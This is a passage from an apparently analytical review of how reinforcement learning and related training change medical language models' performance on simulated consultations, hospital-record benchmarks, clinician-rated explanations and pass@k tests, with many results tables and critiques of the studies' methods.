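| Interview, no options | 58.1 | 62.8 | +4.7 |
| Summary of the interview, options | 83.5 | 84.7 | +1.2 |

Liévin and colleagues describe none of these changes as statistically significant. That may be too cautious for the 4.7-point change. The 95% confidence intervals (55.9 to 60.3 before, 60.1 to 65.5 after) barely overlap, and two independent samples would differ this much by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the result comes from a single training run.

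They also point out that the gains are largest where the model must gather information. But 3.2 of the 4.7 points also appear when the model gets the full vignette and has nothing to ask. The points lost by having to interview the patient fell only from 23.2 to 21.7. Most of the improvement on CRAFT-MD therefore seems to come from naming a diagnosis without answer options, and little of it from better interviewing. The exam score didn't improve, much as exam averages barely moved after rubric training.

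Other tests show better signs of improved interviewing. On 200 cases from real hospital records in AgentClinic, another test with simulated patients, the trained model averaged 15.8 turns, up from 11.2, and its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%. With so few cases, the accuracy gain could be chance (p = 0.079). In 200 new cases with deliberately difficult patients, the model failed to ask a critical question in 43.5% of encounters, down from 65.5%. But these cases came from the same generator as the training cases, and the same kind of judge graded them, so the drop partly measures how much the model learned to score well with that kind of judge.

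Doctors compared 97 pairs of consultations on clinician-written cases without knowing which model was which. They judged that the trained model gathered information more completely in 90.7% of pairs, and they preferred that model overall in 87.6%.

### When only the final decision earns a reward

The reward in *ResidencyRL* pays directly for a thorough history. A closer relative of exam training would let the model ask questions but check only its final decision. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tried this with MedGemma 4B on three artificial tasks. In the diagnostic one, a patient has chest or abdominal pain and a hidden level of risk. The model can ask about any of 18 findings, one at a time, before it chooses among five actions. The reward is

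$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

where *U* is a preset value for taking that action with that patient and *n* is the number of questions. Because the simulator is so simple, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible strategy exactly. It asks 3.9 questions on average.

In one high-risk case, the best strategy is to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which gives a reward of 0.83. After training on this reward, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which gives only 0.17. But most patients in the simulation aren't emergencies, and for them an intermediate action after one question scores quite well.

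Comparing attempts within a group adds to the pressure to ask fewer questions. If several attempts at a case end in the same action, the one with the fewest questions gets the highest reward, and the algorithm reinforces it. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a difference of 0.03 can have a large effect on training, as a small format penalty does with exam items.

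Murphy and Saenz then rewarded informative questions. After each answer, they calculated how much the uncertainty (entropy) about the patient's risk level had fallen and added a fraction λ of that drop to the training reward. In another variant, they trained asking and deciding in separate phases. All tests used the original reward.

| Training on the diagnostic task | Questions per case | Average reward | Moderate-risk cases solved at least once in 12 attempts |
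|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 26% |
| Final decision only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 38% |
| Credit for informative questions | 2.1 | 0.313 | 67% |
| Separate phases, end of training | 5.0 | 0.304 | 74% |

(An attempt counts as solved if its reward comes within 0.03 of the best strategy's. The middle two rows average three training runs and the others rest on one.)

Rewarding only the final decision raised the average reward, but the model, which already asked too few questions, then asked even fewer. Giving it credit for questions helped with moderate-risk patients, but it still asked far fewer questions than the best strategy. The paper also reports worse results for high-risk patients after training on the final decision alone, but the test set contains only two such patients.

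The right amount of credit depends on the task. In a task about anticoagulant doses, a useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33. With λ = 0.03, the question receives a credit of 0.01, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking it, and the model asked 1.2 questions per case. With λ = 0.1, the credit just offsets the penalty, and the model asked 2.7 questions, close to the best strategy's 3.0. With λ = 0.2, the model asked 4.1.

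These are toy environments, with yes-or-no findings and values that no clinician has checked. Their penalty for each question encourages short interviews. Liévin and colleagues applied no penalty until the thirtieth turn, and the median consultation grew during training from about 18 turns to 23. Without any penalty, their model asked about symptoms exhaustively. So reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten an interview, depending on the reward. *Note2Chat* (2026) instead splits the conversation into single turns, each with its own reward, so that asking another question competes directly with naming a diagnosis.

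### Sending emergencies to care

A model can catch every emergency by sending everyone to hospital, so a count of missed emergencies means little without a count of false alarms. The anticoagulant task shows how this can go wrong. After training on the final decision alone, the model's average reward for patients at high risk of a clot rose from 0.396 to 0.627, while the share of attempts with a single question rose from 74% to 91%. Murphy and Saenz conclude that it had learned to treat aggressively without assessing the risk. (Only six patients were in this group.)

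In Liévin and colleagues' 200 difficult cases, where patients may play down their symptoms or resist going to hospital, the share of encounters with a missed red flag (a warning sign of serious illness) fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The share in which the model chose too low an urgency rose from 4.0% to 4.5%, or from eight cases to nine. The model evidently often sends patients to the right place without picking up the warning sign, perhaps because it leans towards caution.

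After training, the judge rated the urgency level as appropriate or nearly so in 96.5% of these cases, up from 90.0%. The other seven cases got a poor rating, but a separate check by a judge found nine in which the urgency level was too low. At least two cases were therefore rated appropriate or nearly so on one measure and too low on the other, which suggests that these measures are imprecise.

The paper gives no separate rate of false alarms, and the reward for difficult cases does little to discourage them. The model loses 3 points for choosing too low an urgency, as many as a perfect consultation earns, while choosing too high an urgency only lowers one of six ratings of the management plan. If the six count equally, that loses at most about 0.17 points. Difficult cases made up only 2% of the training mixture, which may be why the model didn't become much more cautious. On cases from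 outside the training generator, the urgency ratings improved too little to rule out chance (4.74 to 4.80 out of 5).

Who receives the warning also matters. In the published consultation with Wendi, the model files her case as an emergency and tells her, "A provider will be with you shortly to discuss the next steps." That's reasonable if a clinician reads the file at once. If no clinician is monitoring the chatbot, it would have to convince Wendi herself that she needs to go to hospital.

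Asking more questions can conflict with escalating quickly. Another of their cases is a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that often precedes a stroke. The untrained model soon advised emergency care, then invented a medical history for its note. The trained model spent ten turns asking about risk factors and family history before advising emergency care. Liévin and colleagues count this as an improvement and say it caused no meaningful delay. The invented history is a serious fault, but for someone alone at home with these symptoms, the quick advice may well have been the most useful part of either consultation.

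Reinforcement learning can't teach a model to escalate emergencies if the model never attempts it. Murphy and Saenz first trained a copy of their model to imitate examples that included no high-risk patients, and it never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded asking questions raised its average reward on high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share of these patients it could solve at least once in twelve attempts fell from 100% to 14%. The model had learned to avoid the worst mistakes but had nearly lost the correct procedure. Asking questions is also only one of the obstacles. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, small models registered emergencies internally but could still choose the wrong answer letter.

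### Language for the reader

An option letter has no tone or reading level, so rewarding the right letter does not directly reward writing clearly for a patient. Liévin and colleagues had their judge rate communication from 1 to 5. Before training, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.63 for responding to emotions in ordinary consultations, compared with about 4.5 for advice on what to do if things get worse. Training raised its score for responding to emotions to 3.06 and its score for building a relationship from 2.85 to 3.27. With difficult patients, the score for responding to emotions rose more, from 2.74 to 3.57.

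On HealthBench, by contrast, rubric training by Wang and colleagues lowered communication quality by 15 points. One likely reason for the difference is that a model in a consultation can spread its questions and advice over many short messages, while a single HealthBench reply must contain everything that earns points. The doctors who compared the consultations noticed less change than the judge did. On empathy and tone, they rated 62% of the pairs as ties and preferred the trained model in 30% and the untrained one in 8%.

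Oncologists who reviewed consultations with cancer patients complained that the trained model often asked several questions in one message, which could overwhelm someone who has just heard that they may have cancer. Training should have discouraged this, because the simulated patient was instructed to answer only the first question. But when the model asks Wendi, a simulated patient, for the name of her pill and how long she has taken it, she answers both. If other simulated patients did the same, training did little to discourage the habit.

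Long conversations are harder still. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2025) tested models in simulated conversations about mental health, grading them on diagnosis, readability, and how well they conveyed a person's risk and its seriousness. As conversations grew from 5 messages to between 10 and 15, the reasoning model R1's scores fell by 12.8% for conveying risk and 29.6% for diagnosing the hard cases. We can't tell from these figures whether R1's reasoning training caused the declines, because they don't compare it with its base model.

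### Faults of the model and faults of the exchange

A wrong outcome after a consultation isn't always the model's fault. *MTDiag* (2026), citing research on real consultations, notes that patients misunderstand questions, forget things or describe them badly, and that some reject a diagnosis once they hear it. The model has failed if it never asks Wendi which pill she takes, but if it asks and she gives the wrong name, the failure lies in the exchange. Even then, a careful doctor might ask her to read the label.

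The simulated patient in CRAFT-MD accurately answered nearly every question that the vignette covered. When the vignette didn't contain the answer, the patient either said it didn't know or denied the symptom, and a false denial can mislead a model that asked a sensible question. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that their test may underestimate models for this reason. It may also overestimate them, because a patient who never misremembers is easier to interview than a real one. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* gives its simulated patients different states of consciousness and provides objective clinical data separately, since a drowsy patient can't report scan results.

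Liévin and colleagues included evasive patients, whose behaviour seems to have made diagnosis harder. Before training, the model made a good diagnosis in 86.4% of ordinary cases and 81.0% of difficult ones. After training, the figures were 88.4% and 88.0%. The gap shrank from 5.4 to 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that a model can learn to work around some of the patient's evasions. The two sets also contain different diseases, so the patients' behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

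*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compares models' answers to real patients' follow-up questions with the answers doctors gave. Wrong answers became roughly three times as common between a patient's first question and the third. Later questions may be harder, but patients often ask follow-ups because the first answer confused or worried them. By the third question, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial score and Claude Haiku 27.5%. GPT-4o lost 8 points, and the paper interprets this as a sign that shorter, more cautious answers decline less over a conversation. But GPT-4o may have lost a larger share of its score than GPT-5, because 8 points is more than 11% of any starting score below 73.

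None of these tests includes a person who has to act on the advice. A trial with lay people could measure how well they do this if the researchers also gave the model each case as a complete written vignette. If the model solves the written case but the person using it still makes the wrong decision, giving the model more medical knowledge is unlikely to help.

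## Decisions from hospital data and clinicians' ratings of trained models

Most simulated patients come from cases written up with the diagnosis already in mind, whereas hospital records show what doctors did before they knew the outcome. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds the MR-Bench test from hospital records and runs medical models on it alongside the general models they came from, so its results include a measure of transfer.

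### Choosing drugs and procedures from hospital records

MR-Bench uses 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised intensive-care records, with 250 from each of four periods. GPT-4o shortened the diagnosis names and extracted four items from the notes: the present illness, past illnesses, allergies and the drugs the patient was taking on admission. In one task, the model is given part of the patient's prescription list and picks the missing drugs from eight options. In the other, it picks the patient's procedures from eight options, with the wrong ones taken from other patients. More than one option can be correct.

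The questions come from a new source but keep the format of an exam item. Ren and colleagues chose this format because scores for open answers depended too much on which model judged them. The question also lists the diagnoses, so the model being tested doesn't have to make them.

The table compares percent accuracy on MR-Bench with the average across eight existing multiple-choice tests, most of them exams. The changes, in percentage points, are calculated from the paper's figures.

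| Medical model | Base model | Existing tests | Change | MR-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | +7.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 | −10.2 |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 → 59.8 | +5.2 | 40.4 → 39.1 | −1.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 → 58.4 | +3.8 | 40.4 → 41.0 | +0.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 57.8 | +6.3 | 28.5 → 37.3 | +8.8 |
| AlphaMed-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 59.0 | +7.5 | 28.5 → 37.1 | +8.6 |
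| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 61.3 | +9.8 | 28.5 → 39.7 | +11.2 |
| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 58.5 | +7.0 | 28.5 → 43.3 | +14.8 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that exam gains "fail to translate" to MR-Bench, but that describes only some of these models. All nine medical models built on Llama, including five not shown here, improved on MR-Bench, and every one of them gained more points there than on the existing tests. AlphaMed is the closest to a pure case of reinforcement learning on exam items, and its gain carried over in full. (This is the Llama version. The AlphaMed that did so badly on short answers was built on Qwen.)

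The base model seems to matter more than the medical training. HuatuoGPT-o1's training method added 8.8 points on MR-Bench to the Llama version but only 0.6 to the Qwen version. Before that training, the Qwen base was 12 points ahead of the Llama base on MR-Bench, though only 3 ahead on the existing tests. Medical training may have mostly helped the Llama models catch up. Some of that gain could be clinical knowledge, and some could be skill at an awkward format with eight options and possibly several right answers. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical training of this kind, scored 43.6%, higher than any of the small medical models.

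If each admission supplied one question per task, the changes for the two Qwen-based models are small enough to be chance, but MedGemma's loss is too large. Nearly all of that loss comes from the procedures task, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. The Llama-based models didn't show a similar drop, which makes it less likely that MedGemma learned to stop after choosing one procedure because it had practiced on questions with one correct answer.

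The test's answer key is based on what the hospital's doctors did, and another good doctor might have prescribed something else. GPT-5 scored highest, at 64.1%, but without scores from doctors we can't tell how much of the remaining 36% is error. The drug options may also reveal the answer. To test knowledge of drug safety, Ren and colleagues preferred wrong options that interact dangerously with the right one, so a model could ignore the patient and look for the drug that interacts with most of the others.

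### Tests, diagnosis and treatment

Both MR-Bench tasks are about treatment, so low scores could come from the difficulty of choosing treatments as well as from untidy hospital records. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps of a patient's care separately. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnostic and 496 treatment cases, which GPT-4o reorganised from published case reports. The cases describe real patients, but a doctor had already written each one up as a readable account.

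For the diagnostic cases, the model starts with the history and physical examination and asks a simulated patient for test results. It then gives a diagnosis in free text. In another condition it gets every result from the report without asking. For treatment it gets everything, including the correct diagnosis, and writes a plan. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model from January 2025:

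| Step | Measure | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests, one round | Share of the reported tests requested | 43.6 |
| Choosing tests, up to five rounds | Share of the reported tests requested | 40.7 |
| Diagnosis after one round | Accuracy | 71.8 |
| Diagnosis after up to five rounds | Accuracy | 76.2 |
| Diagnosis with every result supplied | Accuracy | 89.8 |
| Treatment plan | Agreement with the reported treatment | 30.5 |

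The model's diagnostic accuracy fell by 18 points when it had to choose its own tests in one round. Allowing more rounds raised accuracy by 4.4 points, though the model requested a slightly smaller share of the reported tests. Qiu, Wu and colleagues suggest that it benefited from going over the results several times. They also found that models often got stuck in loops, requesting results they already had or that the patient had said were unavailable.

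The percentages for different steps aren't directly comparable. The model loses credit for every reported test it doesn't request, even one that made no difference. It diagnosed 72% of cases after requesting fewer than half of the tests, so it evidently didn't need them all. Several treatment plans may be reasonable, but the case report describes only one. The GPT-4o judge could consult web pages as well as the report, which should help, but it could still mark a sound alternative wrong.

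Qiu, Wu and colleagues say the diagnostic scores are high because diagnosis with all the facts supplied resembles the multiple-choice datasets for which developers have long optimised their models. This explanation fits exam rewards, which give a model no credit for requesting a test. It explains the treatment scores less well, since medical exams include plenty of questions about treatment. The study has no before-and-after comparison that could settle the matter. Baichuan-M1, the only medical model among the five, matched DeepSeek-R1 on treatment (30.7%) with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Of the tests it requested, 41.8% were among those reported, the highest share for any model. The comparison doesn't include its general base model, so medical training is only one possible reason for these results.

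All five models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### The same kind of answer at another hospital

A gain can disappear when the data come from a different hospital, even if the task stays the same. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained ChexReason to read chest X-rays. The model learned by imitation from 2,000 examples, then from 1,000 by group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 23% on CheXpert, a dataset like the one it had trained on, but lowered it by 19% on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

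After training, the model's macro-F1 on CheXpert was 0.346. F1 combines the share of real findings that the model detects with the share of its reported findings that are real, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across findings. A perfect score is 1, so the model was still weak on CheXpert after training. If the 23% increase is relative, the score before reinforcement learning was about 0.28.

The imitation stage had improved the NIH score before reinforcement learning began. Berger and colleagues suggest that the teacher's explanations led the model to use features that look the same at every hospital. A reward for correct labels favours anything that predicts the labels in one collection, which could include how often each disease occurs there or how its scanners render an image. Berger and colleagues attribute the drop after reinforcement learning to reinforcement learning itself, because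 NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a model trained with far more resources, shows the same pattern.

ChexReason can't show what happens when a model loses its answer options, because only the source of the images changed. The closest parallel for exam items is training on one exam and testing on another, and text models often do well at that. AlphaMed-8B, whose training questions come from MedQA and MedMCQA, improved on five of the six other tests that Ren and colleagues ran. The exception was JMED, a set of more realistic clinical cases in Chinese, where accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.4%. Ren and colleagues attribute the poor JMED results to mostly English training data. That is probably part of the reason, but the cases also differ from exam items in other ways. The ChexReason result is a good reason to test a model on records from several hospitals, but it gives little basis for predicting that exam training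 will fail on all of them.

### A reward for the explanation

Clinicians can directly judge a model's explanations, which can't be done with an answer key. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 7,112 psychiatric exam items and had three clinicians rate the 8-billion-parameter model's explanations before and after training. Their method, ClinMPO, starts with supervised training, then uses group relative policy optimization with a second model scoring each explanation instead of a program checking the answer letter.

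This reward model learned from 18,569 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-5 generated from 4,474 psychiatry articles. (Experts who reviewed a tenth of them found 83% acceptable.) It sees the correct option and applies criteria that five psychiatry experts wrote:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organisation}}$$

Each $s_j$ is 2 if the explanation handles one clinical matter correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The five matters are the cause of the illness, its symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. Clarity and organisation each add or subtract 1, so the total runs from −2 to 12.

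Suppose two answers choose the right option, but one gives the wrong cause, as InfiMed2's answer about anaemia did. A reward based only on the chosen letter scores them equally. Under this formula, if the answers are otherwise faultless, the one with the right cause gets 12 and the other gets 10, so the update favours the better explanation. The formula has no separate term for choosing the right option, so an answer with the wrong letter and a good discussion can also score highly. The clinical criteria, like yes-or-no rubrics, give an omission and a mistake the same score.

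### What the clinicians preferred

The clinicians rated pairs of explanations for 521 randomly chosen test questions without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the trained model did better than, the same as or worse than the base model.

| Criterion | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 48.9 | 28.8 | 22.3 |
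| Clarity and concision | 63.9 | 33.6 | 2.5 |
| Organisation and logic | 44.7 | 53.2 | 2.1 |

The clinical content improved about twice as often as it got worse, while the writing almost never got worse. Of the five clinical aspects, the interpretation of examination findings improved most, from 0.79 to 0.95 out of 2, which is still less than half of the available credit.

Much of the clinical improvement depended on whether the final answer was correct. The clinical score rose by 2.18 points out of 10 where training corrected a wrong answer, but by only 0.42 where the answer was wrong both before and after training. It fell by 1.88 where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Clarity and organisation improved in all three cases. This could mislead a doctor who relies on the model, because a well-organised explanation makes a wrong answer easier to believe.

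The base model's style probably exaggerates the gains in clarity. One test question concerns a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The correct option is to consult another psychologist about whether to continue. The base model's response is long, unpolished reasoning that switches between two other options and includes the claim that no option offers supervision. The trained model's response identifies the problem and selects the consultation. This answer is clinically better, but almost any training on finished explanations would also have made the base model's answers tidier.

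The clinicians didn't rate the versions that would show which part of the training helped. Lin and colleagues had trained them, and reported their accuracy on all 1,737 test questions, in percent:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| After supervised training | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Then rewarded for the correct option | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| Then rewarded for the explanation (ClinMPO) | 30.4 | 32.4 |

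More than half of the improvement came from supervised training. For the larger model, rewarding the explanation instead of the option added 1.3 points, or 23 questions, which could easily be chance. The setup also put the option reward at a disadvantage, because the training set contained only questions that at least nine of thirteen models, including Qwen3-8B, had answered correctly. Qwen3-8B probably got about nine in ten of them right. When every answer in a group is right, the option reward gives them all the same score and so provides no training signal, while the explanation reward can still distinguish between them.

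The clinicians used the same criteria as the reward, so their ratings show that the model learned what its training rewarded, but not that this learning transfers to a new task. The ratings are still useful because a model can raise an automatic score without convincing a human reader. The reward model was least reliable on the clinical criteria, which carry the most weight. When both it and the clinicians had a preference on clinical grounds, they chose the same explanation in 71.7% of cases, compared with at least 97% for clarity and organisation.

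The test questions are also an unusual selection, because they are the ones that fewer than nine of the thirteen models answered correctly. Medical students who had studied psychiatry got only 30.9% of them right, so some questions may be ambiguous or have an incorrect answer key. On ordinary non-psychiatric exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on each of three tests.

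Lin and colleagues tested the larger model on open-ended tasks by measuring how closely its text matched a reference. On 1,000 medical questions with free-text answers, the word-overlap score rose only from 0.258 to 0.260. It rose from 0.442 to 0.482 on writing notes from conversations between doctors and patients, but that test used only 40 conversations. Word overlap doesn't show whether a note contains a dangerous mistake, and the clinicians didn't read these notes.

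## Whether the training teaches clinical reasoning or sharpens recall

A model that answers better after training may have learned to reason about patients, or it may only have become more reliable at recalling what it already knew. The difference matters for open-ended work because general reasoning skills should carry over to cases unlike exam questions, while more reliable recall may not.

A higher exam score has four main explanations. The table applies each to the woman with chest pain after a long flight.

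| Account | What training changed | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New reasoning | The model can now weigh the flight, the pill and the swollen calf together, which it couldn't do before | It solves cases that the base model gets wrong on every try, including cases that need rules absent from training |
| Better access to stored knowledge | The model already knew that the pill raises the risk of clots, and now brings this up | Recall questions improve at least as much as questions with several steps, and nothing improves where the model never learned the fact |
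| Sharpening | The model diagnosed a clot on some tries, and now does so on most | Accuracy rises on a single try but not over many tries |
| Format compliance | The model already reached the diagnosis, and now ends with the letter C | The gain disappears once a better prompt or a more lenient marking program makes the base model's answers readable |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. Format compliance plays a part, since a better prompt alone produced 17.8 points of the 25.9-point gain that Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured. The other three explanations are harder to tell apart.

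### Many tries instead of one

One way to detect sharpening is to let a model try each question many times. Pass@k is the share of questions that it gets right at least once in *k* tries. For a single question that the model answers correctly with probability *p* on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the base model finds the right diagnosis for a case 30% of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. If training raises the single-try rate to 90%, accuracy on one try triples, but pass@16 hardly changes because the base model could already find the diagnosis. If training instead taught the model to solve cases it had always got wrong, pass@16 would rise.

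*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models with one or a few tries, but the base models did better with many. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, could add new ways of solving problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in an experiment that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a difference of one problem.

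Such before-and-after curves are scarce for medical models. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) provides some for models that read images. The researchers turned twelve image-classification tasks into multiple-choice questions and gave each model up to 16 tries. On a single try, the general base model averaged 24.1% across the tasks. QoQ-Med, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 25.4%, but its pass@k was often lower than the base model's. OctoMed, which learned from written medical examples, averaged 45.2% on a single try and also improved on the base model's pass@k.

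Jeddi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning themselves, on one task at a time. It raised single-try accuracy on the trained task, but not beyond the model's starting pass@16. The gain often carried over to other views of the same organs but hardly to other kinds of image, where pass@16 sometimes fell slightly. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what the model can already do. *MedVLThinker* (2025) interprets its own RLVR gains similarly, suggesting that the trained model gets right in one try what the base model might need several tries to find.

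Multiple choice is a poor format for this test, though. A model that knows nothing and guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time, so its pass@16 is 99%. With eleven options, its pass@16 is still 78%. If training makes the model repeat the same guess on every try, its pass@16 on four-option questions falls to 25%, although it has lost no knowledge. A fall in pass@k on multiple-choice questions may therefore only mean that the model varies its guesses less.

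### Recall questions and reasoning questions

If training teaches reasoning, scores should improve more on questions that take several steps than on questions that need a single fact. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,609 questions from eleven medical test sets this way, using a small classifier trained on MedXpertQA, an exam whose questions already have such labels. The classifier matched the labels 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert did (79%). A classifier that only counts words matched them 72% of the time, so the split is partly between long and short questions. The trained classifier labeled 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as needing reasoning.

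HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues' breakdown by exam suggests that most of this gap comes from differences between the exams, though they take such gaps as a sign that medical models struggle with reasoning. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions, and it is so hard that the model scores about 16% on both kinds. Without MedXpertQA, the model's scores come to 64.0% on reasoning and 61.1% on knowledge.

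Comparing a model's scores before and after training avoids this problem, because the questions stay the same. Thapa and colleagues trained two general models on medical exam questions in several ways. In the last row, the reinforcement learning used 7,627 difficult multiple-choice questions that the classifier had marked as requiring reasoning. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning |
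|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 48.4 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| None, step-by-step prompt | 56.9 | 40.7 | 54.5 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 59.5 | 43.6 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Imitation of written solutions | 60.5 | 47.1 | 55.9 | 41.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 44.8 |

Compared with the step-by-step prompt, reinforcement learning alone added fewer than 3 points for Llama on both knowledge and reasoning questions, and almost nothing for Qwen. After imitation, it added about as much as before for Llama and more for Qwen. These gains were not consistently larger on reasoning questions. Llama gained 3.1 points on knowledge and 1.9 on reasoning, while Qwen gained 2.8 on knowledge and 3.5 on reasoning.

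An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), includes a control in which the reinforcement learning used difficult recall questions instead of reasoning questions. When its results are weighted by exam size, Llama scores 62.7% on knowledge questions and 49.0% on reasoning questions. Training on recall questions thus improved reasoning scores exactly as much as training on reasoning questions did. The paper interprets this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises across types of question, but the same result would be expected if the training mostly improved something that both types need, such as settling on one answer and stating it clearly.

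### Starting from a wrong answer

A doctor often has to abandon a first impression, and a model that can reason should be able to do so too. Thapa and colleagues tested this by writing the first sentence of the model's response and having the model continue. The sentence contained a wrong option, an expression of doubt and a promise to think again.

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | After the misleading start (%) | Relative fall (%) |
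|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 44.4 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| MedReason | 50.4 | 24.4 | 51.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, imitation only | 51.9 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, with reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 45.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama, imitation of m23k solutions | 56.1 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 58.8 | 47.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama, m23k solutions with misleading starts added | 56.6 | 53.8 | 4.9 |

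MedReason lost half its accuracy, mostly by adopting the wrong option it was given. It was trained only by imitation, so this drop isn't evidence against reinforcement learning. Thapa and colleagues' own experiment compared versions from the same training run, and reinforcement learning left the relative fall in accuracy almost unchanged (19.3% and 19.8%). The two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 suggest that reinforcement learning helps a great deal, but Thapa and colleagues trained the imitation-only version themselves and the other is the released model, so the two may differ in other ways.

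Practice with misleading starts helped far more. Thapa and colleagues added one to about a quarter of the training solutions, each followed by reasoning that reached the right answer. The fall in accuracy shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%, and normal accuracy rose slightly. However, the training sentences included the three used in the test and always named a wrong option, so a model could pass by learning to reject whatever option such a sentence proposes. To rule this out, the test would also need sentences that name the correct option, which a model that really reconsiders should keep.

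### Longer reasoning

More reasoning should help a model that reasons well, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained to imitate worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose as the reasoning limit increased to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off. The solutions these models had imitated were mostly around 1,000 tokens long, so a limit of 128 or 256 tokens forced them to answer before they had finished, which may explain part of the rise.

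Huang and colleagues also extended the models' reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. This helps in mathematics, but on medical questions it helped little and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. One question required knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, branches from the internal carotid system. The model trained on 1,000 solutions lacked this knowledge, wrote the longest reasoning of the three models compared, and got the question wrong. The other two, one trained on more solutions and the other larger, had it and needed much less text.

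In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the best reasoning length was much shorter than in *m1*. They used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, calculations and free-text answers, and performance on most tasks peaked at around 512 tokens. On an easier set of questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy. The difference from *m1* probably has more to do with the reasoning lengths each model was trained on than with medicine, since the reward in *Med-U1* can include a bonus for reaching a requested length.

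Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 8.2% to 17.7% on MedXpertQA. Blind guessing should score about 10%, because questions have up to ten options, yet the general 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 6.1%. Unreadable answers probably explain much of these low starting scores, so the gain may overstate the improvement in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues credit the format reward for most of the improvement in exact matches on free-text answers. The jump from 22.7% to 57.6% on medical calculations is harder to dismiss, because a model can't guess a number as easily as a letter.

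### Formulas that training never rewarded

Medical calculations also allow a more direct test of whether a skill reaches new material. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MedCalc, the same collection of calculations. Each question contains a patient's notes and asks for a result such as a risk score. The model has to know the formula, find the right values in the notes, and do the arithmetic. They call their method EHRMIND, and ran it with and without a first stage of imitation on about 2,000 worked examples. These are the accuracies in percent:

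| Type of calculation | Untrained | RLVR alone | Imitation alone | Imitation, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measures | 15.8 | 86.3 | 49.2 | 81.3 |
| Laboratory values | 8.9 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 55.7 |
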